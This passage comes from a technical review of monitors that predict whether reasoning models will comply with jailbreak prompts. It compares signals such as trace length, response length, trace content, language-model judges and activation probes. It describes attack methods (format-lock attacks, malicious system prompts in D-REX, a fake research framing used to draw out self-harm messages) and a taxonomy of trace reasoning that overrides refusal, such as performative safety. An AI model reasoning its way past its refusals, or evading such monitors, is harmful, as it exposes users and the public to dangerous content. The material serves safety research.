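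The blog post has no correction in a copy from 10 June 2026. It still advises operators to monitor trace length and calls a "1.5-1.8x reasoning overhead" for compliant responses a potential early warning. Compliant traces are 1.75 times as long as refusal traces and 1.5 times as long as traces before partial compliance, by the post's averages. The 1.5x figure may therefore come from the comparison with partial compliance, although the post describes the whole range as a comparison with refusals.

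### The labels on the 137 cases

Failure-First used a language model's verdict on a response where there was one, and otherwise used the label from a keyword rule. The language model was either Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a small reasoning model. In an audit, Failure-First counted 4,179 verdicts from Haiku and 1,258 from the DeepSeek model. It also found no language-model verdict for 3,671 of the 12,485 results from models with their safety training intact. Failure-First does not say how many of the 137 cases got their labels from Haiku, the DeepSeek model or the keyword rule.

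The keyword rule and the language models often disagree. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Failure-First's *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong* reports a kappa of 0.126 on 1,989 responses. If each method labelled half of the responses as compliance, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.126 would mean they agreed on 56%.

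The audit also reports a much higher kappa, 0.834, on 42,628 responses, most of them from models with their safety training removed. Both methods almost always label these models' responses the same way, so the audit recommends 0.126 as the figure for ordinary models.

In many of the disagreements, the keyword rule labelled a response as compliance and the language model did not. The audit found 1,164 of these. The language model labelled 758 of them as refusals and put the other 406 in a separate category for responses that claim to refuse but give harmful content. By the definition of compliance used here, the keyword rule was closer to the truth on those 406. Failure-First's *Grader Comparison Report* attributes some of the rule's errors to structural markers such as "Step 1:", which the rule can mistake for compliance even in a response that opens with a refusal.

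A low kappa does not show which method is wrong, and there is little evidence of how accurate the language models are. On 76 responses with human labels, the project's automated labels matched the human ones 84.2% of the time. These human labels only distinguished jailbroken from safe responses, and the project has no human labels for its finer categories.

Failure-First tested seven models as judges on 20 obvious cases, but Haiku and the DeepSeek model were not among them. Six scored 100%. The seventh, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, scored 80% and in one case justified its verdict by citing warnings that were not in the response. On ambiguous cases, agreement between judges fell to a kappa of 0.320.

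Small judges can do much worse. Failure-First used Qwen3 1.7B to label 40 conversations, then found that the model was right on only 3 of 20 test cases. It relabeled some of the conversations with the DeepSeek model, but its account of the mistake gives no accuracy figure for that model. The DeepSeek model is smaller than any of Gao's small judges, which missed at least a third of harmful responses.

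Label errors widen the range of true AUCs that the null result allows. Suppose 16% of the labels in each class are wrong, in line with the 84.2% agreement on the human sample. Random errors at that rate move an AUC about a third of the way toward 0.5. An interval of 0.41 to 0.60 for the observed AUC then corresponds to about 0.36 to 0.65 for the true one.

Response length still predicted the labels on the same 137 cases, so the labels can't be pure noise. This evidence would be weaker if the keyword rule tended to label long responses as compliance, which seems possible for a rule that looks for numbered steps. But Failure-First also compared response lengths using only language-model verdicts on 832 responses from 12 models. The median length was 858 tokens for compliant responses and 434 for refusals, so the keyword rule alone did not create the difference.

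### Trace length between models and within them

In *D-REX*, Krishna, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined trace length on a much larger set of attacks. They ran a competition in which people attacked seven models by writing malicious system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one scenario, the prompt had to make a history tutor subtly promote conspiracy theories. An attack succeeded if the model adopted the malicious plan in its trace but gave a response that looked harmless to the user.

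Models with longer average traces had higher rates of successful attack. But Krishna and colleagues found no consistent trend in success rate when they divided each model's attempts into five equal groups by trace length, or when they compared all the models over the same ranges of length. They conclude that some other property, such as a model's complexity or capability, probably affects both its trace length and its vulnerability.

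The correlation across models is based on only seven points, and one of them may account for most of it. Six of the models had success rates between 37% and 42%. The seventh, Amazon's Nova Pro, had a success rate of 28% and the smallest range of trace lengths.

The comparison within models is better evidence. Krishna and colleagues' standard errors imply about 1,060 to 1,870 attempts per model. Each fifth would then contain more than 200 attempts, and its success rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points. For a model with a 40% success rate, an AUC of 0.58 would correspond to a steady rise from about 30% in the shortest fifth to 50% in the longest. A rise of that size would probably be visible if most of the models shared it. However, Krishna and colleagues published charts without AUCs, and an individual model could still have a real trend even though the models show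 no consistent one.

Their measure of success also differs from compliance with a jailbreak prompt. The user's question is harmless, the response must look harmless too, and the judges read the trace when deciding whether the attack worked. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make the model spend most of its trace planning a nuclear attack while it answers ordinary questions, so trace length depends partly on the attacker's instructions.

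Pooling could explain why the figures from Failure-First vary so much, if each sample contains a different mix of models. For example, *Corpus Pattern Mining* reports that DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which the project both tested and used as a judge, complied at least partly with 59% to 100% of prompts, depending on the test date. If its traces are also longer than average, a sample with many of its responses would show a large difference. This is a guess, because the project has not published trace lengths for each model.

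None of these comparisons shows whether longer reasoning makes a model more likely to comply. Testing that would require experiments that change the length of the trace.

### Response length across providers

Failure-First had much more data on final responses. It compared 798 compliant responses with 953 refusals, from 51 models. Compliant responses averaged 1,356 tokens and refusals 857. Response length separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.651 (95% interval 0.626 to 0.677). At 661 tokens, the threshold with the highest Youden's J, it correctly flags 63% of compliant responses and wrongly flags 37% of refusals. The comparison leaves out 421 partly compliant responses, which averaged 941 tokens.

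Response time shows a similar difference. In *Corpus Pattern Mining*, compliant results took 49.6 seconds on average, while refusals took 25.3 seconds. These times include network delays and the time taken to write the response, so they are a poor measure of how long the model spent on its trace.

The project describes the length signal as universal because compliant responses were longer on average at all nine providers, but its AUCs for those providers are less uniform. The intervals in the last column of this table were calculated from the project's figures using the Hanley-McNeil formula.

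| Provider | Compliant / refusing responses | Mean tokens, compliant / refusing | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36 / 45 | 1,879 / 511 | 0.836 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Nvidia | 104 / 158 | 2,789 / 1,162 | 0.784 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Meta-Llama | 106 / 131 | 464 / 270 | 0.733 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Mistral | 43 / 94 | 633 / 559 | 0.674 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 63 / 61 | 2,160 / 1,612 | 0.657 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
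| Ollama | 360 / 226 | 1,132 / 1,002 | 0.613 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Liquid | 39 / 31 | 1,440 / 1,075 | 0.512 | 0.38 to 0.65 |
| Qwen | 17 / 23 | 1,470 / 1,077 | 0.482 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Meta | 12 / 40 | 294 / 269 | 0.456 | 0.27 to 0.64 |

A few very long responses can raise an average without making the typical compliant response longer. Suppose three compliant responses have 100, 200 and 3,000 tokens, and three refusals have 300, 400 and 500. The compliant responses average 1,100 tokens and the refusals average 400, but the compliant response is longer in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.33. A few long responses probably had a similar effect on the Qwen results, where compliant responses were 36% longer on average but the AUC was 0.482.

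Failure-First tested the consistency of direction with a one-sided sign test on the averages from nine providers. All nine pointed in the expected direction, which gives p = 0.002. If we use AUCs instead of averages, seven of the nine providers are above 0.5, and the same test gives p = 0.09.

The low AUCs for Qwen and Meta are also weak evidence of a failure. They are based on 17 and 12 compliant responses, below the project's minimum of 20 per class for this analysis, and both intervals extend above 0.6. Response length clearly separated compliance from refusal at six providers, and the data from the other three are inconclusive.

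The nine rows add up to 1,589 responses, 162 fewer than the full sample, and 144 of the missing responses are refusals. Failure-First does not explain the gap, although it says the full sample came from the same nine providers.

Differences between providers do not seem to have inflated the overall result. Counting only pairs of responses from the same provider gives an AUC of 0.65, and a simple average of the nine AUCs gives 0.64, both close to the pooled 0.651. This check cannot rule out an effect of pooling models within a provider, because each provider covers several models, and Ollama is a program for running open models from many companies.

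### Differences between models

The AUC of response length can be much higher for individual models. It was 0.887 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 0.864 for Mistral Large and 0.760 for Llama 3.3 70B. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so response length can work well even when a trace precedes the response.

In the Failure-First analysis that used only language-model verdicts, the ratio of the median length of compliant responses to that of refusals varied widely across 12 models. It was 30.56 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.52 for Devstral 24B, a coding model from Mistral. After a correction for the number of tests, compliant responses were significantly longer than refusals in seven models. The other five had no significant difference, and in two of those the median compliant response was shorter than the median refusal. Larger models did not have reliably higher ratios.

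Failure-First attributes the variation to the models' architecture and training, but the prompts or how a provider serves the model may matter too. The ratio was 1.08 for a free version of Llama 70B and 3.27 for a paid version. If both run the same model, architecture and training cannot explain the difference.

The project concluded from this analysis that a length threshold must be calibrated separately for each model and should not serve as a general safety layer. However, its study of token counts promotes response length as a "model-agnostic" detector.

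Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger signal in a single model. In *Just Ask Jev*, they tested a commercial classifier on several kinds of AI failure and used response length as a simple baseline. For jailbreaks, they used responses to harmful requests by Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model without a reasoning trace. Response length in characters had an AUC of 0.946 on StrongREJECT, 0.908 on HarmBench and 0.848 on a set from JailbreakBench. They left out a fourth set because Phi-4-mini had complied with only one of its 100 prompts.

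The commercial classifier reached 0.993, 0.965 and 0.963 on the same three sets. Guo and colleagues conclude that detecting refusals partly amounts to measuring length. Across the 38 benchmarks they could score, which also cover failures such as flattery and deception, length had a median AUC of only 0.508.

These figures are probably higher than Failure-First's 0.651 partly because all the responses come from one model, so a single threshold does not have to fit the refusal styles of 51 models. The samples are small, though. The JailbreakBench set has 64 responses, about 15 of them compliant, so the interval around 0.848 runs from about 0.72 to 0.98. The model also writes no trace, so these results don't show whether trace length indicates compliance.

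### Structured output and models without safety training

Response length can help detect compliance when refusals are short and compliant answers are long. This pattern can reverse when an attacker asks for the harmful content as JSON, YAML or program code, which Failure-First calls a format-lock attack. A compliant model then fills in a compact structure with little explanation, while a model that refuses may write several sentences about why the request is harmful. In *VerbosityGuard*, Failure-First reports that compliant responses to these attacks were often shorter than refusals, in a test of 205 traces from eight models. A detector that flags long responses would miss these short compliant responses and might flag the refusals.

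Devstral's low ratio may have the same cause, since Failure-First describes the model's compliant responses as bare code or data and its refusals as explanations. An attacker could also shorten a compliant response without a special format, by telling the model to answer in one sentence.

Labeling errors could explain some of the reversal. The *Grader Comparison Report* notes that language-model judges sometimes label a well-formed JSON response as a jailbreak even though its contents are harmless or empty. Such mistakes would add short responses to the compliant group. Failure-First does not report how often they occur, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

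Response length is harder to use with models whose safety training has been removed, because they rarely refuse and so provide few short, standard refusals to compare with compliance. In Failure-First's database, these models' responses are also nearly the same length whatever the label (about 217 characters in the compliant cases), so length cannot separate the outcomes.

When the project included these models in a character count across its wider database, compliant responses averaged 333 characters and refusals 1,006, the opposite of the token result. Failure-First blames the 7,893 compliant responses from models without safety training, but excluding them raised the ratio of compliant to refusal length only from 0.33 to 0.39. The project attributes the remaining difference to compressed Qwen models, which also gave short responses.

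In *Corpus Pattern Mining*, compliant responses average 946 tokens but only 442 characters, which would be less than half a character per token. Failure-First suggests that compliant responses contain more code, but even code usually has more than one character per token. The two averages probably cover different sets of responses, because many results in the database have no token count. The reversed character result therefore does not show that response length fails to indicate compliance on ordinary models.

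## Predicting the outcome from what the trace says

A token count can't distinguish a 1,100-token trace that plans a harmful answer from one of the same length that lists reasons to decline. Someone who reads the traces should do better. Chan and colleagues tested this by giving people, language models and classifiers a harmful request and a model's trace, and having each predict whether the response would be safe.

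### How the comparison worked

The traces came from five open models. Three belong to the s1.1 series (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), whose developers fine-tuned existing chat models on 1,000 science and mathematics samples from DeepSeek-R1. The other two are a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with 800,000 samples. None of the five had further safety training after learning to reason, and all complied with most of the harmful requests. The requests came from three benchmarks, StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (200) and SORRY-Bench (450).

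In the main comparison, each model could think for 500 tokens, or about 33 sentences. Chan and colleagues cut every trace after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and had the model write a new response from each cut. The benchmark's evaluator labelled each response. For s1.1-7B, the StrongREJECT prompts produced 10,263 examples. Most contain only part of a trace, so the monitors often had to judge without the model's full reasoning. Examples from the same prompt also share most of their text, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples would.

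Chan and colleagues compared several kinds of text monitor with a probe trained on the model's activations. One monitor was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model given only written instructions. Another was ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the labelled examples. They also ran each benchmark's evaluator on the trace instead of the response, and predicted a harmful response whenever the evaluator classified the trace as harmful.

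### Text monitors and the probe

Safe responses are the positive class here, so F1 measures how well a monitor finds refusals. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for s1.1-7B.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (the paper's baseline) | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Always predicting "safe" (calculated) | 42.5 | 39.2 | 49.7 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
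| Evaluator run on the full trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The paper's baseline predicts "safe" at random, as often as safe responses occur in the training data. Always predicting "safe" also makes no use of the trace, but it scores much higher because it labels every refusal correctly and 27% of its predictions on StrongREJECT are correct. GPT-4.1-nano beats this rule by about 10 points on StrongREJECT, compared with 25 over the random baseline. ModernBERT beats the rule by only 1 point, and the probe beats it by 27.

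The text monitors gave mixed results on s1.1-32B, which refused more often. On StrongREJECT, always predicting "safe" for that model would give an F1 of 61.9. The evaluator run on the full trace beat this with 66.2, but GPT-4.1-nano (51.6) and ModernBERT (42.1) scored well below it. A badly placed threshold can lower F1, but ModernBERT's PR-AUC on these traces was 45.0 against a chance level of 44.8, so its scores hardly separated the outcomes at any threshold. The evaluator's PR-AUC was 76.5. The probe did better than the evaluator, with an F1 of 75.1 and a PR-AUC of 83.1.

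ModernBERT's results were uneven. It came within 9 points of the probe on HarmBench, but on SORRY-Bench its F1 varied by 11 points either way across five random seeds. Learning to predict refusals from a few hundred distinct prompts is probably hard for a classifier that has to find the relevant wording by itself.

The advantage of activations over text is also less consistent in PR-AUC than in F1. On the two models distilled from R1, the StrongREJECT evaluator, a text classifier, had a higher PR-AUC than the probe. It was applied to each paragraph separately, and a trace counted as harmful if any paragraph did. On the Qwen model it scored 53.2 and the probe 52.7, a difference well within the spread of the results. On the Llama model it scored 61.1 and the probe 54.2, a difference larger than the probe's spread of 4.7. On s1.1-14B, the best text classifier and the probe scored almost the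 same, at 58.4 and 58.6.

The probe still had the higher F1 on all three of these models. It was trained on labelled examples of this task, whereas the evaluator used a threshold meant for judging responses. Part of the probe's lead may therefore reflect a better threshold, and an operator could probably narrow the gap by recalibrating the evaluator.

Another of the paper's comparisons is unreliable. The ModernBERT figures for the distilled Llama model are identical to those for s1.1-7B, including the spread, which suggests a copying error.

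Chan and colleagues also tried stronger readers, giving GPT-4.1 up to 100 labelled examples in its instructions and testing o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both did worse than the probe. They could not test a large language model fine-tuned for the task, because OpenAI's moderation system blocked their attempt to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the data. The results therefore don't show how much a well-trained reader could get from the text.

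Unreadable traces do not explain the weak results. Chan and colleagues inspected thousands of traces and found coherent English throughout. None of the human annotators complained about readability. Longer traces made the task slightly harder for the text classifiers, but the probe's F1 stayed near 70 at every length.

### What people made of the traces

The seven annotators, all computer science graduate students who knew language models well, predicted outcomes for the same 60 test examples. One group could first study 100 examples with the correct labels, and the other group received only the task instructions.

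| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labelled examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Without labelled examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.50 |

The group with examples did slightly worse, but the gap of 0.05 is no larger than the spread within either group, and each group had only three or four people. This is too little evidence to conclude that studying examples does harm. Still, the examples did not visibly help, and a probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both groups.

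Accuracy was also unimpressive. If 27% of the test responses were safe, as in the full StrongREJECT set for s1.1-7B, someone who answered "unsafe" for all 60 would have been right 73% of the time.

In interviews afterwards, annotators said the traces rarely gave a definite signal. Some had relied on trace length or on words such as "illegal", although they noticed that neither was consistently related to the outcome. Chan and colleagues conclude that annotators picked up accidental patterns, including transition words that have nothing to do with safety. The group given examples agreed less, which fits this explanation, since people who learn different accidental patterns from the same examples will disagree more on new cases.

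Some annotators barely used the examples, which further weakens the comparison between the groups. One didn't look back at them because the task felt intuitive. Another studied them for more than an hour without finding a workable strategy, and a third estimated that studying them fully would take at least 12 hours. The probe needed no reading time, and for a service handling thousands of traces, that matters more than a few points of F1.

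### Language models as forecasters

Larger language models look more capable in a newer comparison. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) had three models act as judges, reading traces from seven reasoning models and predicting whether the response would be harmful. The judges saw each trace without the user's prompt. They were instructed to infer what response would follow from the trace, rather than rate the trace itself, and had to answer in one word.

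| Judge | AUC on R1-Llama-8B and four Qwen3 models | AUC on two Gemma 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.74 |

These AUCs are far above the 0.503 that Failure-First found for trace length. The Gemma figures are less certain, with standard errors of 6 to 8 points compared with 3 to 4 for the other models. The larger judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored about 6 points higher on average than Qwen3-8B.

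However, the test prompts make the task easier than detecting jailbreak compliance. They come from WildGuardMix, which combines jailbreak prompts and openly harmful requests with harmless ones, and this mix can inflate the AUC. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their weaker results are more relevant to detecting jailbreak compliance.

Many of the alarms were false, even on the mixed prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 of the Qwen3-8B judge on four of the models in an appendix. We can use these three numbers to work out the judge's other rates, including the share of its alarms that were false.

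| Model that wrote the traces | Harmful responses | Share the judge caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 13% | 85% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 55% | 26% |

For Qwen3-14B, the judge's accuracy was 85%, lower than the 93% it would have reached by always answering "safe". About three in four of its predictions of harm were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the harmful responses.

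### Why harmful words do not settle the outcome

The simplest way to use the text is to assume that a harmful trace leads to a harmful response. Running the StrongREJECT evaluator on the traces of s1.1-7B tests this assumption. The evaluator's PR-AUC was 58.7 against a chance level of 27.0, so harmful content in the trace helps predict a harmful response. GPT-4.1-nano had nearly the same F1 as the evaluator, and Chan and colleagues suspect that it also relied on harmful content in the trace, even though it was instructed to make a prediction about the response.

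The assumption fails in both directions. A model may have to name the harm to recognise it, and it may work through part of an answer before declining. The mace trace described earlier is an example. A longer trace also gives the model more room to write something that triggers a false alarm.

The opposite failure, a safe-looking trace followed by a harmful response, is more dangerous. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran the safety classifier WildGuard on both the trace and the response, and found this failure in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. These percentages seem small because most responses in the datasets are harmless. If they count all responses, even 3% would be about a quarter of the harmful responses from R1-Llama-8B on WildGuardMix and about 40% of those from Qwen3-14B.

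Some of these cases may be classifier errors, since WildGuard's developers built it to judge prompts and responses, not traces. The two examples that Chrabąszcz and colleagues print also differ considerably in severity. In one, a user asks for ideas for prank-calling a friend. A 4-billion-parameter model stresses in its trace that the ideas should be harmless, then suggests in its response that the user pretend to be a stranded hiker. WildGuard labelled the response harmful, but it departs only slightly from the harmless ideas described in the trace.

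In the other example, a user asks a 14-billion-parameter model to simulate messages that promote self-harm, supposedly for research on cyberbullying. The trace contains a plan to write realistic and varied messages while avoiding "actual harmful content", but the response contains messages that encourage suicide. The trace contains nothing for a harmfulness classifier to flag, because the model has not yet written any of the messages.

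A careful reader could still have predicted this outcome. The trace describes what the response will contain, and WildGuard labeled it "not a refusal". The same is true of the prank-call trace. The classifier rated both traces safe because their wording was mild, although the model was plainly preparing to do what the user asked. A monitor that checked whether the model was preparing to answer would have flagged both.

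Such a monitor would need to know whether the request was harmful, since a model should prepare to answer a harmless one. The judges in the comparison above had to guess the request from the trace, and they may have performed worse as a result.

### Safety talk that changes nothing

Warnings and legal concerns also appear in traces that lead to harm, even though they look like evidence of a coming refusal. *HarmThoughts* makes it possible to count them. The benchmark assigns one of 16 labels to each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces from four open reasoning models. The labels describe what a sentence contributes to the reasoning rather than its topic.

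| Group | Label | What the sentence does | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal Suppression | Recognises the need to refuse, then overrides it | 0.5% |
| | Constraint Reframing | Recasts the request as acceptable, for example as education or fiction | 1.2% |
| | Performative Safety | Adds a warning while still going ahead | 1.2% |
| | Intent Rationalization | Gives the user a benign motive to justify helping | 1.4% |
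| | Persona Adoption | Takes on a role that sidesteps safety rules | 0.7% |
| | Task Decomposition | Divides the harmful task into steps | 14.3% |
| | Domain Knowledge | Supplies harmful details or procedures | 39.2% |
| | Harmful Verification | Checks the harmful content for accuracy | 2.8% |
| | Challenge Engineering | Works around an obstacle to the harmful task | 4.3% |
| | Obfuscation | Explains how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
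| Safety-preserving | Risk Acknowledgement | Notes possible harm without deciding what to do | 5.1% |
| | Safe Alternative | Proposes something legitimate instead | 2.5% |
| | Compliance Check | Refers to a law, rule or policy | 0.9% |
| Neutral | Intent Assessment | Considers what the user wants, without a conclusion | 13.8% |
| | Ethical Deliberation | Weighs principles without a decision | 1.3% |
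| | Filler | Adds nothing | 7.5% |

The benchmark includes only traces labeled harmful or partly harmful in an earlier dataset, but they still average nearly five safety-preserving sentences each. A keyword monitor that treated "illegal" or "dangerous" as a sign of refusal would register many false signs of refusal in these traces.

Performative Safety is the clearest form of safety talk that doesn't change what the model does. One example in the benchmark reads "So maybe I should still discourage it but explain how it's done." The intention to comply is clear from that sentence alone, but often it isn't. Under the benchmark's rules, a remark that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution counts as Risk Acknowledgement if a refusal follows, and as Performative Safety if harmful compliance follows.

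This rule makes sense for describing a finished trace, but a monitor that reads the trace as the model writes it cannot apply the label yet, because the label depends on what comes next. A study that predicted compliance from the count of performative sentences would be using part of the outcome as a predictor.

The benchmark also measures how well detectors recover the labels. The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 16 labels.

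| Detector | Macro F1 over 16 labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples in its instructions | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.41 |
| Linear probes, depending on the model | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.64 |

Distinguishing harmful sentences from all others was much easier than the finer distinctions, which the detectors struggled with, and linear probes scored above 0.85 on it. Fine-tuning helped enough for a model with 3 billion parameters to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the suspicion that the text contains more information than the off-the-shelf readers in Chan and colleagues' comparison extracted.

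The fine-tuned Llama model labelled 77% of sentences correctly, but its macro F1 was only 0.64, so it probably did worse on rare labels than on common ones. The five labels closest to a choice between refusing and complying (Refusal Suppression, Constraint Reframing, Performative Safety, Intent Rationalization and Persona Adoption) together make up only 5% of the data, while sentences that supply harmful knowledge make up 39%. A detector can therefore have high accuracy by recognising most of the harmful content and still miss the point where the model's reasoning turns away from refusal.

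These scores measure agreement with another language model's labels. Human annotators labelled only 691 sentences, with good agreement (kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 in two groups), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset from their examples. The benchmark's main check on the machine labels compares how often each label occurs in the human and machine sets. The frequencies match closely, but that doesn't show that the labels agree on individual sentences.

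Many traces may have no turning point. *HarmThoughts* locates the first sentence that carries out part of the harmful task and examines the five sentences before it. In 70% of the traces that contain such a sentence, those five include neither safety language nor any attempt to justify complying. Some form of justification or suppressed refusal preceded the harmful content in about 25% of traces from DeepSeek-R1-8B and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B.

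The benchmark has no traces that led clearly to refusal, so it cannot show which labels distinguish compliance from refusal. A label that is common before compliance might be just as common before refusal. Intent Assessment, for instance, makes up 14% of the sentences, but a model also has to assess the user's intent before refusing.

### Whether the trace treats refusal as an open question

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript under review, does include both outcomes. It classifies whole traces by how the model treats the choice between complying and refusing. In a "deliberative" trace, the model treats the choice as difficult and considers both sides. In an "assessment" trace, it evaluates the request but treats the decision as straightforward. A "minimal" trace has little or no reasoning about safety.

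The manuscript covers 2,844 traces written in response to harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. GPT-4o-mini sorted the traces without seeing the responses.

| Trace type | Share of traces | Refused harmful prompts | Complied with benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% |
| Assessment | 18% | 61% | 97% |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% |

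The manuscript describes the assessment result as an imbalance in accuracy, with 97% correct on benign prompts and 61% on harmful ones. For detection, the same numbers are simpler to read as compliance rates. After an assessment trace, models complied with 97% of benign prompts and 39% of harmful ones, compared with 81% and 19% after a deliberative trace. Models therefore complied more often with both kinds of prompt when they treated the decision as straightforward, which is correct for benign prompts but a failure for harmful ones.

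Harder prompts might produce both more deliberation and more refusals. To check this, the manuscript examines 297 prompts on which some models wrote deliberative traces and others wrote assessment traces. On the harmful prompts among them, models complied after 98 of 241 assessment traces and 87 of 501 deliberative ones. A detector that flagged every assessment trace would catch 53% of the compliant responses and wrongly flag 26% of the refusals, for an AUC of 0.64.

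That is about as good as the 0.651 that Failure-First found for response length, and the signal is available before the model responds. It is still a weak detector, since 59% of the flagged traces would have ended in refusal.

Even on matched prompts, differences between models could distort the pooled comparison, as they can for trace length. Whenever two trace types occurred on the same prompt, different models wrote them. Deliberative traces made up 85% of the traces from Qwen3 235B, compared with 26% of those from o4-mini. According to the manuscript, the pattern also holds within individual models, but the strength of the signal varies. On prompts where both models deliberated, DeepSeek-R1 refused 95% of the harmful requests and Qwen3 refused 86%. Qwen3 also refused 43% of the benign ones, compared with 27% for R1.

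The categories are blurry. Three language models sorted a sample of 150 traces and agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.48. Of the traces that GPT-4o-mini called deliberative, a majority vote moved 20% to the assessment category. Simulating errors at this rate across the full dataset raises the refusal rate for harmful prompts after assessment traces from 61% to between 67% and 71%. The gap between assessment and deliberative traces shrinks from 20 points to about 12.

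For the OpenAI models in the sample, GPT-4o-mini probably sorted summaries, because OpenAI's API does not return raw reasoning. A summariser may leave out brief hesitations or make a hesitant trace sound more decided. This could partly explain why o4-mini had so few deliberative traces while refusing 96% of the harmful prompts.

The manuscript also warns of circularity. A trace often contains language that reveals the decision, and GPT-4o-mini may have used it when sorting. If so, that would undermine a claim that deliberation makes models safer, but a detector can still use such language. If a trace ends with the model settling on an outline for the answer, the outline is useful evidence whether or not the earlier deliberation affected the choice.

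What the model says it will do next is therefore a more promising sign of compliance than what it says about danger. The useful signs are a plan for the contents of the response, an argument that the request is acceptable, and no serious consideration of refusing. Harmful vocabulary appears both when a model plans an answer and when it recognises a bad request, and warnings appear before both compliance and refusal. A model can also explicitly decide to refuse and still comply, as in the cases that Failure-First counted.

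## Predicting the outcome from activations

A model can conclude in its trace that it should refuse and then comply anyway, so even a perfect monitor of the text would miss some cases. A probe uses the model's activations instead, which may contain information about the coming response that the text lacks. On harmful requests, Chan and colleagues' probe had a higher F1 than all the text monitors they tried. Later work has examined where in the trace a probe works best and whether it still works on new data.

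### How to train a probe

Training a probe requires a set of prompts, a model whose activations the researcher can record, and a judge. Ri and colleagues use a simple procedure.

The researchers ran the model once on each prompt to generate a reasoning trace and a response, then labelled the response as refusal or compliance. They kept one vector from each run, the final-layer activation at the first thinking token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this vector has about 4,000 numbers.

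They rescaled each number to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the prompts. Then they replaced the thousands of numbers with 100 weighted sums of them, called principal components, which capture the directions in which the vectors vary most. With only 9,250 prompts, a classifier given thousands of inputs could easily find accidental patterns that fit the training labels but fail on new prompts. Fewer inputs reduce this risk.

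Finally, they fitted a logistic regression. If z is the list of 100 numbers for one prompt, the predicted probability of refusal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The weights w and the constant b are the only parts of the probe that training adjusts. Training looks for the values that minimise

−Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The last term penalises large weights, again to discourage accidental patterns.

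To test the probe, Ri and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. They recomputed the rescaling and the principal components each time from the training parts alone, so that no information about the test prompts leaked into the probe. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how well the probe would do on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

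### A probe on the first thinking token

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts, including 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Easier benchmarks would have been of little use because the models already refuse most of the prompts in them.

The 2,885 benign prompts come from datasets of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, for instance because of alarming words. For the probes, Ri and colleagues added two more datasets of this kind, bringing the benign total to 6,750. The four classifiers that voted on each label were WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

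The table gives the AUC for predicting refusal over harmful and benign prompts together. The compliance and refusal rates come from the main set of 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign prompts.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused benign prompts | AUC, first token's activation | AUC, first token's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 |
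| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The AUC range in the paper's text, 0.840 to 0.948 (with a balanced accuracy of 0.763 to 0.878), probably describes harmful or benign prompts taken separately. It could also come from an earlier version of the analysis, since the abstract on the conference page gives an AUC of at least 0.85.

The last column is a control, for which Ri and colleagues trained a similar probe on the first token itself instead of its activation. This probe was near chance for three of the models, as we would expect from the stock openings described earlier, so the probe on activations must be using something other than the opening word.

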